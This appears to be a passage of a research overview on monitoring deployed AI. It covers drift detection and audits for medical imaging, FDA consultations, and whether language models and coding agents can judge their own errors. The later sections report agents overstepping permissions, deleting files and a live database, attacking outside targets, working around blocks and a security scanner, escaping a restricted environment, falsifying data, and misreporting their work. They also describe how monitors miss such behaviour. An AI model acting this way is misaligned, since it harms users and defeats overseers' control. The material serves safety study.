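The researchers then simulated changes by replacing between 5% and 50% of a 4,000-image sample with images of patients from one group. The combined test detected a 5% replacement with patients aged 18 to 35, but detected replacements with patients over 65 or with inpatients only at 30%. Group size may explain part of the difference. Young adults made up only 6% of patients, so a 5% replacement nearly doubles their share to 11%, while a 30% replacement raises the share of over-65s from 62% to 73%. But the test was better at detecting extra inpatients, the largest patient class, than extra outpatients, so group size can't fully explain the difference.

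The test's sensitivity depended heavily on sample size. With 4,000 images, it detected extra male patients once they replaced 40% of the sample. With 500 images, it didn't come close to raising an alarm, even at 50%. A clinic that takes 40 chest X-rays a day would need 100 days to collect 4,000, and the software would have analyzed all of them by then.

Changes in the patients or equipment sometimes lower performance. In *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support*, researchers tested a network that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays. Their drift test clearly detected switches to another scanner manufacturer and to younger or older patients. A switch to images from the emergency department gave a weaker signal, at the 0.05 limit. The network's AUROC fell in all cases.

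Badea and colleagues tried to distinguish detectable changes from harmful ones. They altered X-rays in 30 ways, for example by blurring, rotating or darkening them, and ran them through two public networks. With 200 images per group, a test on the networks' internal features raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and a test on their outputs did so in 52%. On unaltered images, each test raised one or two false alarms in 30 for each network.

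Next, the researchers shifted the internal features only in directions that don't affect the output of the network's last layer. The outputs stayed the same to 13 decimal places, so no diagnosis could change, yet the feature test raised an alarm all six times and the output test never did. In a follow-up with two other networks, they shifted the outputs instead. The output test detected all four of the larger shifts, which made the predictions worse, and the feature test detected none of them.

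Of the signals the researchers tested, the change in the average predicted probability best predicted a rise in the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1. Its typical error was 0.007, about half that of a simple guess based on other kinds of image change. But for a fall in AUROC, the same signal did worse than the simple guess. A hospital would have to decide which kind of error matters before choosing what to monitor. The image changes were simulated, and the first two networks fell short of the quality standard the researchers had set beforehand. The other two met that standard and again produced feature alarms when the outputs had not changed.

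### Late, missing and sampled answers

When outcomes do arrive, they may come from an unrepresentative group. Suppose software flags 100 of 1,000 patients for a biopsy, and 40 of those 100 have cancer. Nobody tests the other 900, ten of whom also have cancer. The hospital then learns about all 60 false alarms but none of the ten misses. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) calls such outcomes selective labels. In its healthcare experiments, an estimator that corrected for both selection and a changed patient population tracked performance more reliably than methods that corrected for only one.

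A random audit avoids this problem, because specialists check a sample of all cases, including those the software considered normal. The difficulty is the size of the sample. If the software is right 90% of the time and specialists check n = 100 cases a month, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03,

or 3 percentage points. Measured accuracy will therefore usually land anywhere between 84% and 96% even if nothing has changed.

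Suppose the hospital raises an alarm when an audit finds 16 or more errors. At 90% accuracy, this happens in about 4% of months. If accuracy falls to 87%, the chance of an alarm rises only to about 22%, so the audit misses the fall in nearly four months out of five. At 10,000 cases a month, that fall means 300 extra errors a month. Specialists would have to check about 670 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting it with a 5% false alarm rate. At 100 cases a month, that takes nearly seven months. Measuring a monitor's miss rate takes even more cases, because only the cases where the system failed count toward it.

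The audit sample also has to change when the mix of patients changes. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that always checks 90 men and ten women because that was once the mix of its patients. If the software is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, the audit will find an error rate of about 9%. If the mix reverses, the true error rate rises to about 19%, but the audit will still find about 9%. If a drift test detected the new mix, the hospital would know to change its sample.

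Combining a small audit with an automatic estimate can make better use of the specialists' time. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) takes this approach, and its tests include a language model that judges another model's answers. Suppose an automatic judge marks 92% of 10,000 answers as right. In a random sample of 100, it marks 91 as right, but a specialist accepts only 87 of those and agrees that the other nine are wrong. The judge overstated accuracy by 4 points in the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 answers is 88%. Its standard error is about 2 points, compared with 3.4 for the specialist's sample alone. The paper reports more accurate and timely monitoring than with either true answers or automatic ones alone. The correction works even if the judge is biased, but a judge that often disagrees with the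 specialist saves little work.

### What the FDA has asked about monitoring after release

The US Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, including software that reads X-rays. Its latest document on the subject, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is a discussion paper, not draft or final guidance. It was published on 18 August 2026, with comments due by 19 October, and covers devices built on generative AI, such as language models.

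According to *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the paper describes three ways to monitor a device after release: repeating benchmark tests, having clinicians review samples of its work, and watching for drift or declining performance. These would catch different problems. A fixed benchmark can reveal that an update has made the model worse, but not that the patients have changed. A drift test can detect that change, but it doesn't show whether the answers are still right. Clinician review can measure errors directly if it uses the sample sizes worked out above.

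The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards, and who should do that monitoring. Such a trade would rely heavily on tools that might miss a fall in performance of several points for months. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the agency has suggested this trade before but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make it. She adds that some of the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers.

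FDA's earlier *Request For Public Comment* (2025) covered AI-enabled devices more broadly. The agency said the tests companies mostly rely on, which use past data or fixed benchmarks, "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It asked which measures and tools hospitals and companies already use, how they combine automatic monitoring with expert review, and what triggers a closer check. It did not propose a maximum error rate or a minimum number of cases to audit.

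A draft guidance from January 2025 gives more specific recommendations. It covers how and when companies should describe their monitoring plans in applications to sell a device, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. MedTech Dive still described it as a draft in April 2026. On 2 October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is among the FDA's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

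## Can a language model tell when its answer or its work is wrong?

Users can ask a language model whether its last answer was right, which they can't do with software that reads X-rays. The reply comes from the same network as the answer, so a gap in what the network has learned may affect both. Engineers can also look for signs of error in the probabilities the model computes as it writes, in its repeated answers to the same question, and in its internal activations.

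### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and usually picks one partly at random. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. Long answers therefore score low even when they are right. For example, an answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.98, has a probability of less than 0.02. Engineers usually take an average per token instead.

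A language model's token probabilities depend as much on wording as on truth. "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" give the same answer, but the model divides probability between them. A false sentence made of common phrases can also have a high probability at every token.

The other simple signal is stated confidence, the model's written estimate of how likely it is to be right. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) compared the two signals on recorded runs of Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, in three simulated environments: household chores, a text adventure game and online shopping. At every step the model chose an action and stated its chance of finishing the task. The average entropy of its token probabilities predicted success with an AUROC of 0.74, 0.67 and 0.81, respectively. Its stated confidence scored 0.52, 0.58 and 0.46. Part of the gap comes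 from steps where the model gave no number, which Hathidara counted as 50%. Without those steps, stated confidence scored 0.61 on the chores and 0.62 on the adventure game, still below token entropy.

### Agreement among repeated samples

A language model that is guessing will probably give a different answer if asked again. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures this variation. Engineers ask the same question several times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy of the shares of answers in each group, as they would for the predictions of an ensemble. If a model asked ten times for the capital of Australia answers Canberra every time, the entropy is zero, and it rises as the answers split among different cities.

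| Meaning of the ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 10 Canberra | 0 |
| 6 Canberra, 3 Sydney, 1 Melbourne | 0.90 |
| 10 Sydney | 0 |

Without the grouping, ten different wordings of "Canberra" would have an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30, the same as ten different cities. Even with it, the first and last rows have the same score, although every answer in the last row is wrong.

More samples would not separate those two rows, because they only improve the estimate of what the model tends to answer, which may be wrong. If a model makes the same mistake 95% of the time, all ten samples will contain it in about 60% of trials. If it makes the mistake half the time, that happens in about 0.1% of trials. Checking for agreement therefore catches unstable guesses but misses errors the model has learned, such as a misconception that was common in its training data. An ensemble of image classifiers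 has the same weakness, but its networks are at least trained separately, while repeated samples all come from one network.

The method is also harder to apply to long pieces of work. Ten repairs to the same program may look different and all be correct, so engineers would have to compare what the repaired programs do. Producing ten repairs also takes about ten times as much computation as producing one.

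### Probes that read the model's activations

A correctness probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Engineers collect questions with known answers, record the list of activations h as the model handles each one, and note whether the model was right. They then fit weights w and a constant b so that

1/(1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

is close to 1 for right answers and close to 0 for wrong ones. SAFE, the failure detector for robots, works in much the same way. A probe adds very little computing, and it can even run before the model has answered. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, cite a probe that predicts accuracy from the question alone.

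Because the labels come from an answer key, a probe could in principle catch an error that the model makes every time, but only if the activations behind the error differ from those behind a right answer. They may not differ if the model learned "Sydney" in the same way that it learned true facts. A probe fitted to trivia questions may also fail on program code, just as detectors built on familiar images can fail on new ones.

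### How coding agents rated their own repairs

Kadavath and colleagues showed in 2022 that language models can predict, to some extent, which factual questions they will answer correctly. Long tasks are harder to judge because success depends on many steps. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three of the strongest models available, on 100 programming tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. A typical task required changes to about 107 lines across four files, and an attempt could take 15 minutes.

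For each task, one agent wrote a patch (a set of changes to the code). Other agents built on the same model then estimated the chance that the work would pass the benchmark's tests. Some saw only the task and the original code, some saw a partly finished attempt, and some saw the finished patch. All could read files and search the code but not run it. The table gives the average estimates, to within about a percentage point.

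| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

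The success rates that the models predicted after finishing the work were two to three and a half times the actual ones. Their estimates also ranked the patches poorly, and Gemini's and Claude's rankings were close to guessing. If engineers had used the estimates from the ordinary review, sending every patch below 70% to a person and accepting the rest, they would have missed 72% of the failures.

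The size of this overconfidence depends partly on how hard the tasks are. If a newer model solved 73% of them and its judge still predicted a 73% success rate, the overconfidence would disappear without any improvement in self-assessment.

For all three models, the AUROC was slightly higher before the work than after it, although the later judges had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch leads the judge to give less weight to the difficulty of the task. One task was to add support for a new dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the judge estimated a 45% chance of success and cited the difficulty of finding the setting's exact name without outside documentation. After reading a tidy patch, the later judge estimated 82%, but the patch failed. The explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. With 100 tasks, the 95% intervals for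 GPT's AUROC overlap, running from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it.

Estimates of success fell as the work went on. Claude's average was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% halfway and 17% at three quarters, by then below the actual success rate. A falling estimate would have been a poor warning of failure, because estimates fell about as much for work that succeeded as for work that failed. Claude's fell slightly more on the successes, by 46 points compared with 38. Only Gemini's judge got better at distinguishing successes from failures, with its AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64.

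### Telling the judge to look for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also told some judges to look for faults in the finished patch before estimating its chance of success. One patch, which ultimately failed, was supposed to make a library website return an extra identifier for each book. It added the identifier to the list of fields that the site requests from its database. The ordinary judge called this change consistent with the rest of the code and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting judge read further, found that another function would still leave the identifier out of the result, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

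Across the three models, the share of failed patches with an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. That is still a high miss rate, and the lower estimates would also mean that a person has to check more good patches. The review took nearly twice as many steps and cost $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23.

Lowering confidence estimates helps sort good patches from bad only if the estimates fall further for the bad ones. Searching for bugs lowered GPT's estimates by 12 points on failed patches and 11 on successful ones. Engineers could get the same benefit by subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate. When the researchers instead rescaled GPT's ordinary estimates with a curve fitted to known outcomes, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell to 1 percentage point, compared with 30 after the search for bugs. The rescaled estimates were still no better at picking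 out the bad patches.

Gemini and Claude showed signs of getting better at telling failed patches from successful ones. Estimates fell by 18 points on Gemini's failed patches and 5 points on its successful ones, and by 16 and 8 points on Claude's. With so few successful patches, neither difference was statistically significant. Gemini's judge rated GPT's patches more generously than its own, so leniency towards a model's own work doesn't explain the general overconfidence.

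These results cover judges that could only read. An agent that can run the program gets evidence that doesn't depend on its own opinion, and a failed test is hard to dismiss. But if the agent writes the tests itself, it may test the wrong thing for the same reason it wrote the wrong code.

### What models predicted before and during coding tasks

In December 2025, Barkan and colleagues reported overconfidence in a wider range of models. They first asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python problems before writing any code. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most ranked the problems better than chance. Larger and newer models were generally no better at this ranking. Among the Claude models, however, overconfidence fell with general ability, and the ranking, measured by AUROC, seemed to improve.

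A second experiment gave the models a chance to learn from their results. Each model was offered nine programming jobs in a row and could decline any of them. A correct program earned $1, and a wrong one lost $1. The researchers chose the jobs so that the model could do half of them, which meant that accepting every job would earn nothing on average. After each attempt, they told the model whether it had succeeded, and it could still see the earlier jobs.

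GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many jobs as before and earned about nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 soon declined about half, and its profits rose, although its AUROC did not. For example, a hypothetical model that accepts 95% of the jobs it can do and 80% of those it can't earns 7.5 cents per offer. If a higher confidence threshold reduces those rates to 70% and 30%, it earns 20 cents, even though it ranks the jobs the same way. The models' decisions were close to rational given their stated confidence, so most of the lost profit came from overestimating their chances of success.

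The third experiment covered 499 longer programming tasks, with up to 70 tool calls each. Ten models estimated their chance of success after every call and again after submitting their work. Only four had a significantly higher AUROC at the end than after the first call. The Claude Sonnet models quickly became confident on tasks they went on to solve, which at first raised their AUROC. But their confidence also gradually rose on tasks they were failing, and by the later steps their AUROC had fallen below its starting value. Models trained to reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

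Barkan and colleagues saw confidence rise during the work in the Sonnet models, whereas Kaddour and colleagues saw it fall in Opus 4.5. Differences in set-up could explain this. Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent doing the work, which could run its code. Kaddour and colleagues had another agent read the record of the attempt, and their tasks were harder.

### Training an agent to predict failure

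The models above received no special training for these forecasts. Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B to make them, using a reward that depends on how the whole attempt turns out. If the agent states confidence c at some step and the attempt ends in success (Y = 1) or failure (Y = 0), the reward for that step's confidence is

1 − (c − Y)².

The agent scores highest on average when it gives an honest estimate. If its true chance of success is 20%, it averages 0.84 by stating 20% and 0.48 by stating 80%. The agent attempted each training task six times, and the outcomes served as the labels, so nobody had to mark individual steps.

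Hathidara then tested the agent on household chores it hadn't trained on. Four versions of the reward cut the average calibration error from 42 percentage points to between 5 and 12. Much of this improvement came from the agent learning that failure was common. Only about 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts ran longer. An agent that always stated a 6% chance of success would therefore have a calibration error near zero.

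Ranking also improved somewhat. Over the first three steps of each attempt, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%, compared with 20% for all attempts. The agent completed about as many tasks as before.

An agent can score well on this test just by recognising easy tasks. Suppose it states 60% throughout every attempt at an easy task and 10% throughout every attempt at a hard one. Its AUROC across tasks will be high, but it can't tell which attempt at the easy task is going wrong. Hathidara therefore also compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. On the household chores, training didn't detectably improve the agent's ability to tell them apart in the early steps. The agent had learned which tasks it would probably fail, which can help decide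 when to call a person before starting but is little help in judging an attempt in progress.

Even before training, the agent did worse within tasks than a simple rule that ignores everything the agent does and gives later steps lower scores. The table shows the AUROC for attempts at the same task, with Qwen2.5-14B as a larger model for comparison.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Step number only, all steps | 0.75 | 0.68 |
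| Untrained agent's confidence, all steps | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Untrained agent's confidence, compared at the same step number | 0.63 | 0.62 |

The rule works because successful attempts end when the task is done, while failed ones run longer. An attempt that reaches step 40 is probably failing. The same pattern helps the Progress Probe for robots, whose suspicion score rises with time. The rule gives no early warning, though. Over the first three steps its AUROC is 0.50, no better than chance. The last row of the table, which removes the advantage of knowing the time, shows that the agents' confidence did carry some information of its own.

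In the text adventure, training did improve early forecasts within tasks, by 0.07 over the first three steps. Hathidara could not determine whether the confidence reward caused this or the agent had just become more consistent about stating a number. Only 15 to 20 of the test tasks in the household environment had both successful and failed attempts. The models are also small and the environments simple, so larger agents could behave differently.

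Training also changed which signal was best. In separate runs where the model was trained on recorded attempts, stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.72 in the text adventure and 0.85 in the shopping task. Token entropy, previously the better signal, fell to 0.40 and 0.43, worse than guessing. Training had made the model more certain of its wording, especially on steps that led to failure. A monitor that relies on token probabilities may therefore stop working after a model update.

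### Can a model report on its own internal state?

A model might judge its work better than an outside reader could if it had access to information that isn't in the text. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview, calls the evidence for such access mixed. In one experiment, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, a model's judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched its own token probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

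In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) changed a model's internal state directly to test whether the model had access to it. He recorded a Claude model's activations when it was asked about bread and subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern for "bread". He then added this pattern to the activations during an unrelated conversation, told the model that someone might have injected a thought, and asked whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model noticed the injection before mentioning the word and then named the concept correctly.

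Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The injections did not make it say yes to unrelated questions, so a general push towards "yes" can't explain the result. But when Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, two of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the injected concept. He calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

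In a test closer to catching a mistake, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's own reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into its earlier activations, it tended to accept the word as intended. The model was apparently checking the word against its earlier internal state, so the check failed when that state had been altered to match.

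How often a model reports an injection depends heavily on its training and the wording of the prompt. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that Gemma3-27B, an open model, detected 10.8% of injections at one strength. After the researchers removed an internal direction linked to refusing requests, it detected 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Before it was trained as an assistant, the same model reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues raised detection in a Qwen model from 0.3% to 39.9% by showing it a document that argued AI introspection was possible, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Signs of the injection were present inside the Qwen model even when it reported noticing nothing.

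Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, measured the gap between what activations contain and what a model reports. They disturbed the activations for one of nine sentences, asked the model which one, and trained a linear probe to find it from the activations alone. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, the probe was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, which is chance. By the end of its basic training, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. When the researchers disturbed the activations a few layers later in the network, the finished model scored only 37.7%.

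The probe even worked on an untrained network with random weights, where it was right 37.2% of the time. A strong disturbance evidently leaves a trace that is easy to detect, so a model could find it without any general ability to inspect its own reasoning. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites earlier work in which models could not reliably distinguish a change to their internal state from a manipulation of their input. They may be detecting that something is odd without detecting its source.

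Kaddour and colleagues suggest that Lindsey's results point to a mechanism for self-assessment. That is a large step, because the patterns Lindsey injected disturb the model's normal processing, while a false belief learned in training is part of that processing. A model that learned "Sydney" as the capital of Australia may have no disturbance to notice when it gives that answer.

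## Can an AI agent tell that it has gone beyond what it was allowed to do?

An AI agent can complete its task and still do something the user never allowed. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a casual request to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth is a backup with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, deleted all five. It would still pass a test that checked only whether the rubbish was gone.

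A model's judgement of whether a program is correct can be compared with test results. But the folder contains no list of files that the agent may delete, so both the agent and any monitor have to work out the limits from the request. Qu and colleagues call an action overeager if the request authorises it neither openly nor by implication, and it either changes something or reads sensitive data. A program can detect changes by comparing the folder before and after, but it is harder to determine which actions the request authorised.

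### Limits that the user leaves unstated

Qu and colleagues built 500 scenarios of this kind and ran them on four coding products. Each scenario had two versions, identical except that one included a paragraph stating what the agent was allowed to do. In a paired comparison, Claude Code overstepped in 0.0% of runs with the paragraph and 17.1% without it. The agent was better at following a stated limit than at inferring one.

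The product mattered as much as the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product. The lowest rates came from OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing. Asking leaves the judgement to a person, but people may stop reading the questions. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests.

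Ji and colleagues tested agents on 69 maintenance tasks for software systems, such as deleting old files or restarting a service. They worded each task in 32 ways without changing the correct action. Some versions named the target exactly, while others used a phrase like "the old one" that fitted several items. Agents crossed at least one boundary in 56% to 68% of runs, apparently counting only runs in which they acted. Vague targets caused most of the actions on the wrong object. Agents were barely less willing to act when there were signs that a mistake would damage a shared, live system. This is a bad sign for self-monitoring, because a careful agent would ask more often when the stakes are higher.

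A real case in 2026 followed the same pattern. An agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, deleted the company's live database and backups, although it was reportedly supposed to change only a test copy of the system. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of such violations, calls them "pervasive yet silent" because an agent can commit them and still score well on task completion. Permission rules and purpose-built tools reduced the violations by up to 52% without lowering task performance.

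### Knowing the limit and crossing it

An agent may recognise a limit and still cross it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on its flagship model, describes a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In some runs, Astra attacked outside targets, for example by trying to insert malicious code into other people's software.

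This happened in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In a group of runs chosen as more likely to provoke violations, Astra considered the permitted scope in its written reasoning every time, yet often went on to exceed it. It also frequently considered that the environment might be simulated, so it might behave differently in a real one.

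OpenAI tested what agents do after reaching an obvious barrier, such as an "access denied" message. At the highest reasoning setting, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In another test, a second model blocked a command and told the agent not to try anything similar. Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs and Astra in none. The lower rates may mean that agents respond better to an explicit instruction than to an error message, but the two tests also used different tasks. OpenAI ran both tests without the safeguards used in its products.

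Written rules about when to ask for approval also helped, but they helped the weaker model, Sol, more than Astra. In simulated office work designed to invite mistakes, OpenAI gave the models a policy listing actions that need the user's approval, such as purchases. The share of runs with a harmful or unauthorised outcome fell from 18.8% to 8.0% for Sol and from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra.

### The same action rated as the model's own

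Developers often ask an agent to review its own action before it takes effect. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether a model judges an action more leniently when the action appears to be its own. They presented actions for rating in three ways:

- **In a new conversation.** The user's message contains the action and asks the model to rate it. This was the baseline.
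- **After the model's previous reply.** The action appears in that reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **Within the same reply.** The model produces the action and rates it straight away.

The main tests covered programming and computer use. In one programming test, models wrote patches for problems from SWE-bench, an older benchmark related to the one Kaddour and colleagues used, and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. In another, the researchers planted comments in the code that instructed the model to do something insecure. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed these instructions, then asked the models to rate the risk or decide whether to approve the patch.

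A third test used 200 prepared computer-use situations, half of them involving phishing or scam emails. In a fourth, the model handled a company's email under threat of being replaced and could forward confidential documents to outsiders. The researchers also ran simpler tests with multiple-choice questions, essays and short stories. The models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, ranged from small ones to Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. The paper gives the number of models as ten but lists eleven.

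Only the patch-correctness test had definite right answers, because the researchers could run each patch against the benchmark's tests. When a model rated its own patches in a new conversation, the AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the model's previous reply, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same reply.

The AUROC fell because ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones. The starting AUROC of 0.99 is surprisingly high, since Kaddour and colleagues' judges, which also worked from a fresh context, did little better than guessing on harder tasks. SWE-bench's problems and solutions are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training, which makes the drop more informative than the starting level.

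The shift was sometimes large when the models judged risk. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a planted instruction when the patch appeared to be its own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the same disclosure appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

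### Why the bias was strongest for fresh work

In a new conversation, telling a model that it had written a patch made little difference to its ratings. Average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. The bias appeared when the patch was placed in the conversation as if it were the model's own reply.

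The leniency was also much stronger when the model had actually produced the action. Khullar and colleagues placed patches written by other models in a model's previous reply, then had that model rate them. The ratings rose much less, and often not at all. The AUROC for patch correctness stayed at 0.99 in both self-attributing formats when another model had written the patches. If the wording of the request had caused the leniency, it should have appeared no matter which model wrote the patch.

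Khullar and colleagues conclude that models recognise their own answers in some way. Earlier research found that models tend to prefer text they find predictable, which includes their own. But familiarity alone can't explain the result, because the text was just as familiar in the new conversation, where the bias was absent. The bias seems to require both that the model wrote the text and that the conversation presents it as the model's own. They compare this to people defending a decision because they made it, but leave the mechanism inside the model to future work.

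Longer reasoning before the rating did not reliably reduce the bias. Seven of ten models showed the opposite bias with essays they had not written, judging them more harshly on average when the essays were presented as their own. But in the prepared computer-use situations, models were more lenient towards actions they had not produced when those actions were presented as their own.

### Testing a monitor on other systems' actions

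Engineers often test a monitor on a fixed collection of examples, because they can label it once and reuse it. If other models or people produced the examples, the test can entirely miss a model's bias toward its own work. Suppose a model acting as a monitor blocks patches it rates below 5, and it blocks 95 of 100 bad patches from such a collection, including 30 that it rates 3 or 4. If it gives equally bad patches of its own two extra points, 30 more out of 100 would pass, and the miss rate would rise from 5% to 35%.

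A more realistic test would have the agent produce its own actions and then rate them in the format the product uses. A simpler remedy is to move the action into a new conversation before asking for the rating. This takes more computation than a follow-up question, which can reuse work the model has already done. It also doesn't fill gaps in the model's knowledge.

The experiments were short and simple, and included few cases in which a model did something seriously harmful without being steered towards it. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. The size of the bias in a current agent that works for hours is unknown, but engineers can measure it with the same comparison.

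### Asking the agent to report its violations

Developers can also train a model to report its own violations. In December 2025, researchers at OpenAI proposed a method called confessions, in which the model admits violations in a report separate from its answer. Khullar and colleagues count confessions among the methods that present work to a model as its own, so self-attribution bias could affect them. But they did not choose any of the models they tested for having been trained to confess, and such training might counteract the bias.

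Even an honest report can cover only the violations the agent recognises. An agent that mistook a password backup for rubbish could truthfully say it had deleted only what looked like rubbish. To catch that mistake, someone would need a list of the deleted files or a judge who understood what the backup was for.

Agents' ordinary reports can also be false. OpenAI tested its models on programming tasks chosen to provoke misleading claims, such as claiming to have run checks they had not run. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol made such claims four times as often as Astra. In another test, the search tool was unavailable, and Sol failed to mention this in its final message ten times as often as Astra.

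Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task and found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. In response to some follow-up questions, Astra repeated the false claims to a person or withheld a correction. Apollo warns that Astra's low rates are weak evidence, because Apollo had only three days for testing and Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test.

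### Monitoring whole sequences of actions

Developers therefore run separate monitors alongside their agents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why the company rebuilt its monitoring after employees began using a model designed to work alone for long periods. In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post the results of a training experiment only to Slack, which the company uses for messaging. The experiment's own instructions were to publish them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. After about an hour, the model got out of its restricted environment and published the results on GitHub.

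In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A security scanner blocked its first attempt, but the model then got past the scanner. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was avoiding the scanner. The model's own words were enough to reveal the violation, but it did not treat the violation as a reason to stop. OpenAI paused access to the model after incidents like these.

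Checking one action at a time can miss a violation spread over several steps. Reading a customer file, compressing a folder and uploading an archive can each be routine, but together they may send private data out of the company. OpenAI's newer monitor follows the whole sequence, looks for signs that the agent is bypassing a limit, and can pause the session and ask the user to review it. An agent can also hardly notice that it is breaking an instruction it has lost track of. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs and trained them to do better.

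OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. OpenAI reports that they caught considerably more of the violations and that those they missed were all of low severity, but it gives no miss rate. One of the missed actions was a command that would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop on that machine, but it timed out before it ran. Another was a failed attempt to enter other employees' computing environments. Some engineers might rate these as more severe than OpenAI did.

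The replay also used known situations, and OpenAI had built its new safety tests from such failures. The replay is therefore a useful check on whether the repairs worked, but weaker evidence about new kinds of violation. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access, though this would not include any violations that went undetected.

### What the monitor flags in everyday work

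Before releasing Astra, OpenAI estimated how often it would overstep in everyday programming. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own employees and had both Astra and Sol carry out the final step of each in a simulation. A monitor then rated the severity of their behaviour from 0 to 4, where 3 means that a reasonable user would probably not expect the behaviour and would strongly object to it.

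The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's tasks (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%) at level 3, and none higher. Even if every flag for Sol was mistaken, the monitor's false alarm rate at this level was only about 0.14%. The flags don't give the miss rate, because nobody checked all the other tasks by hand.

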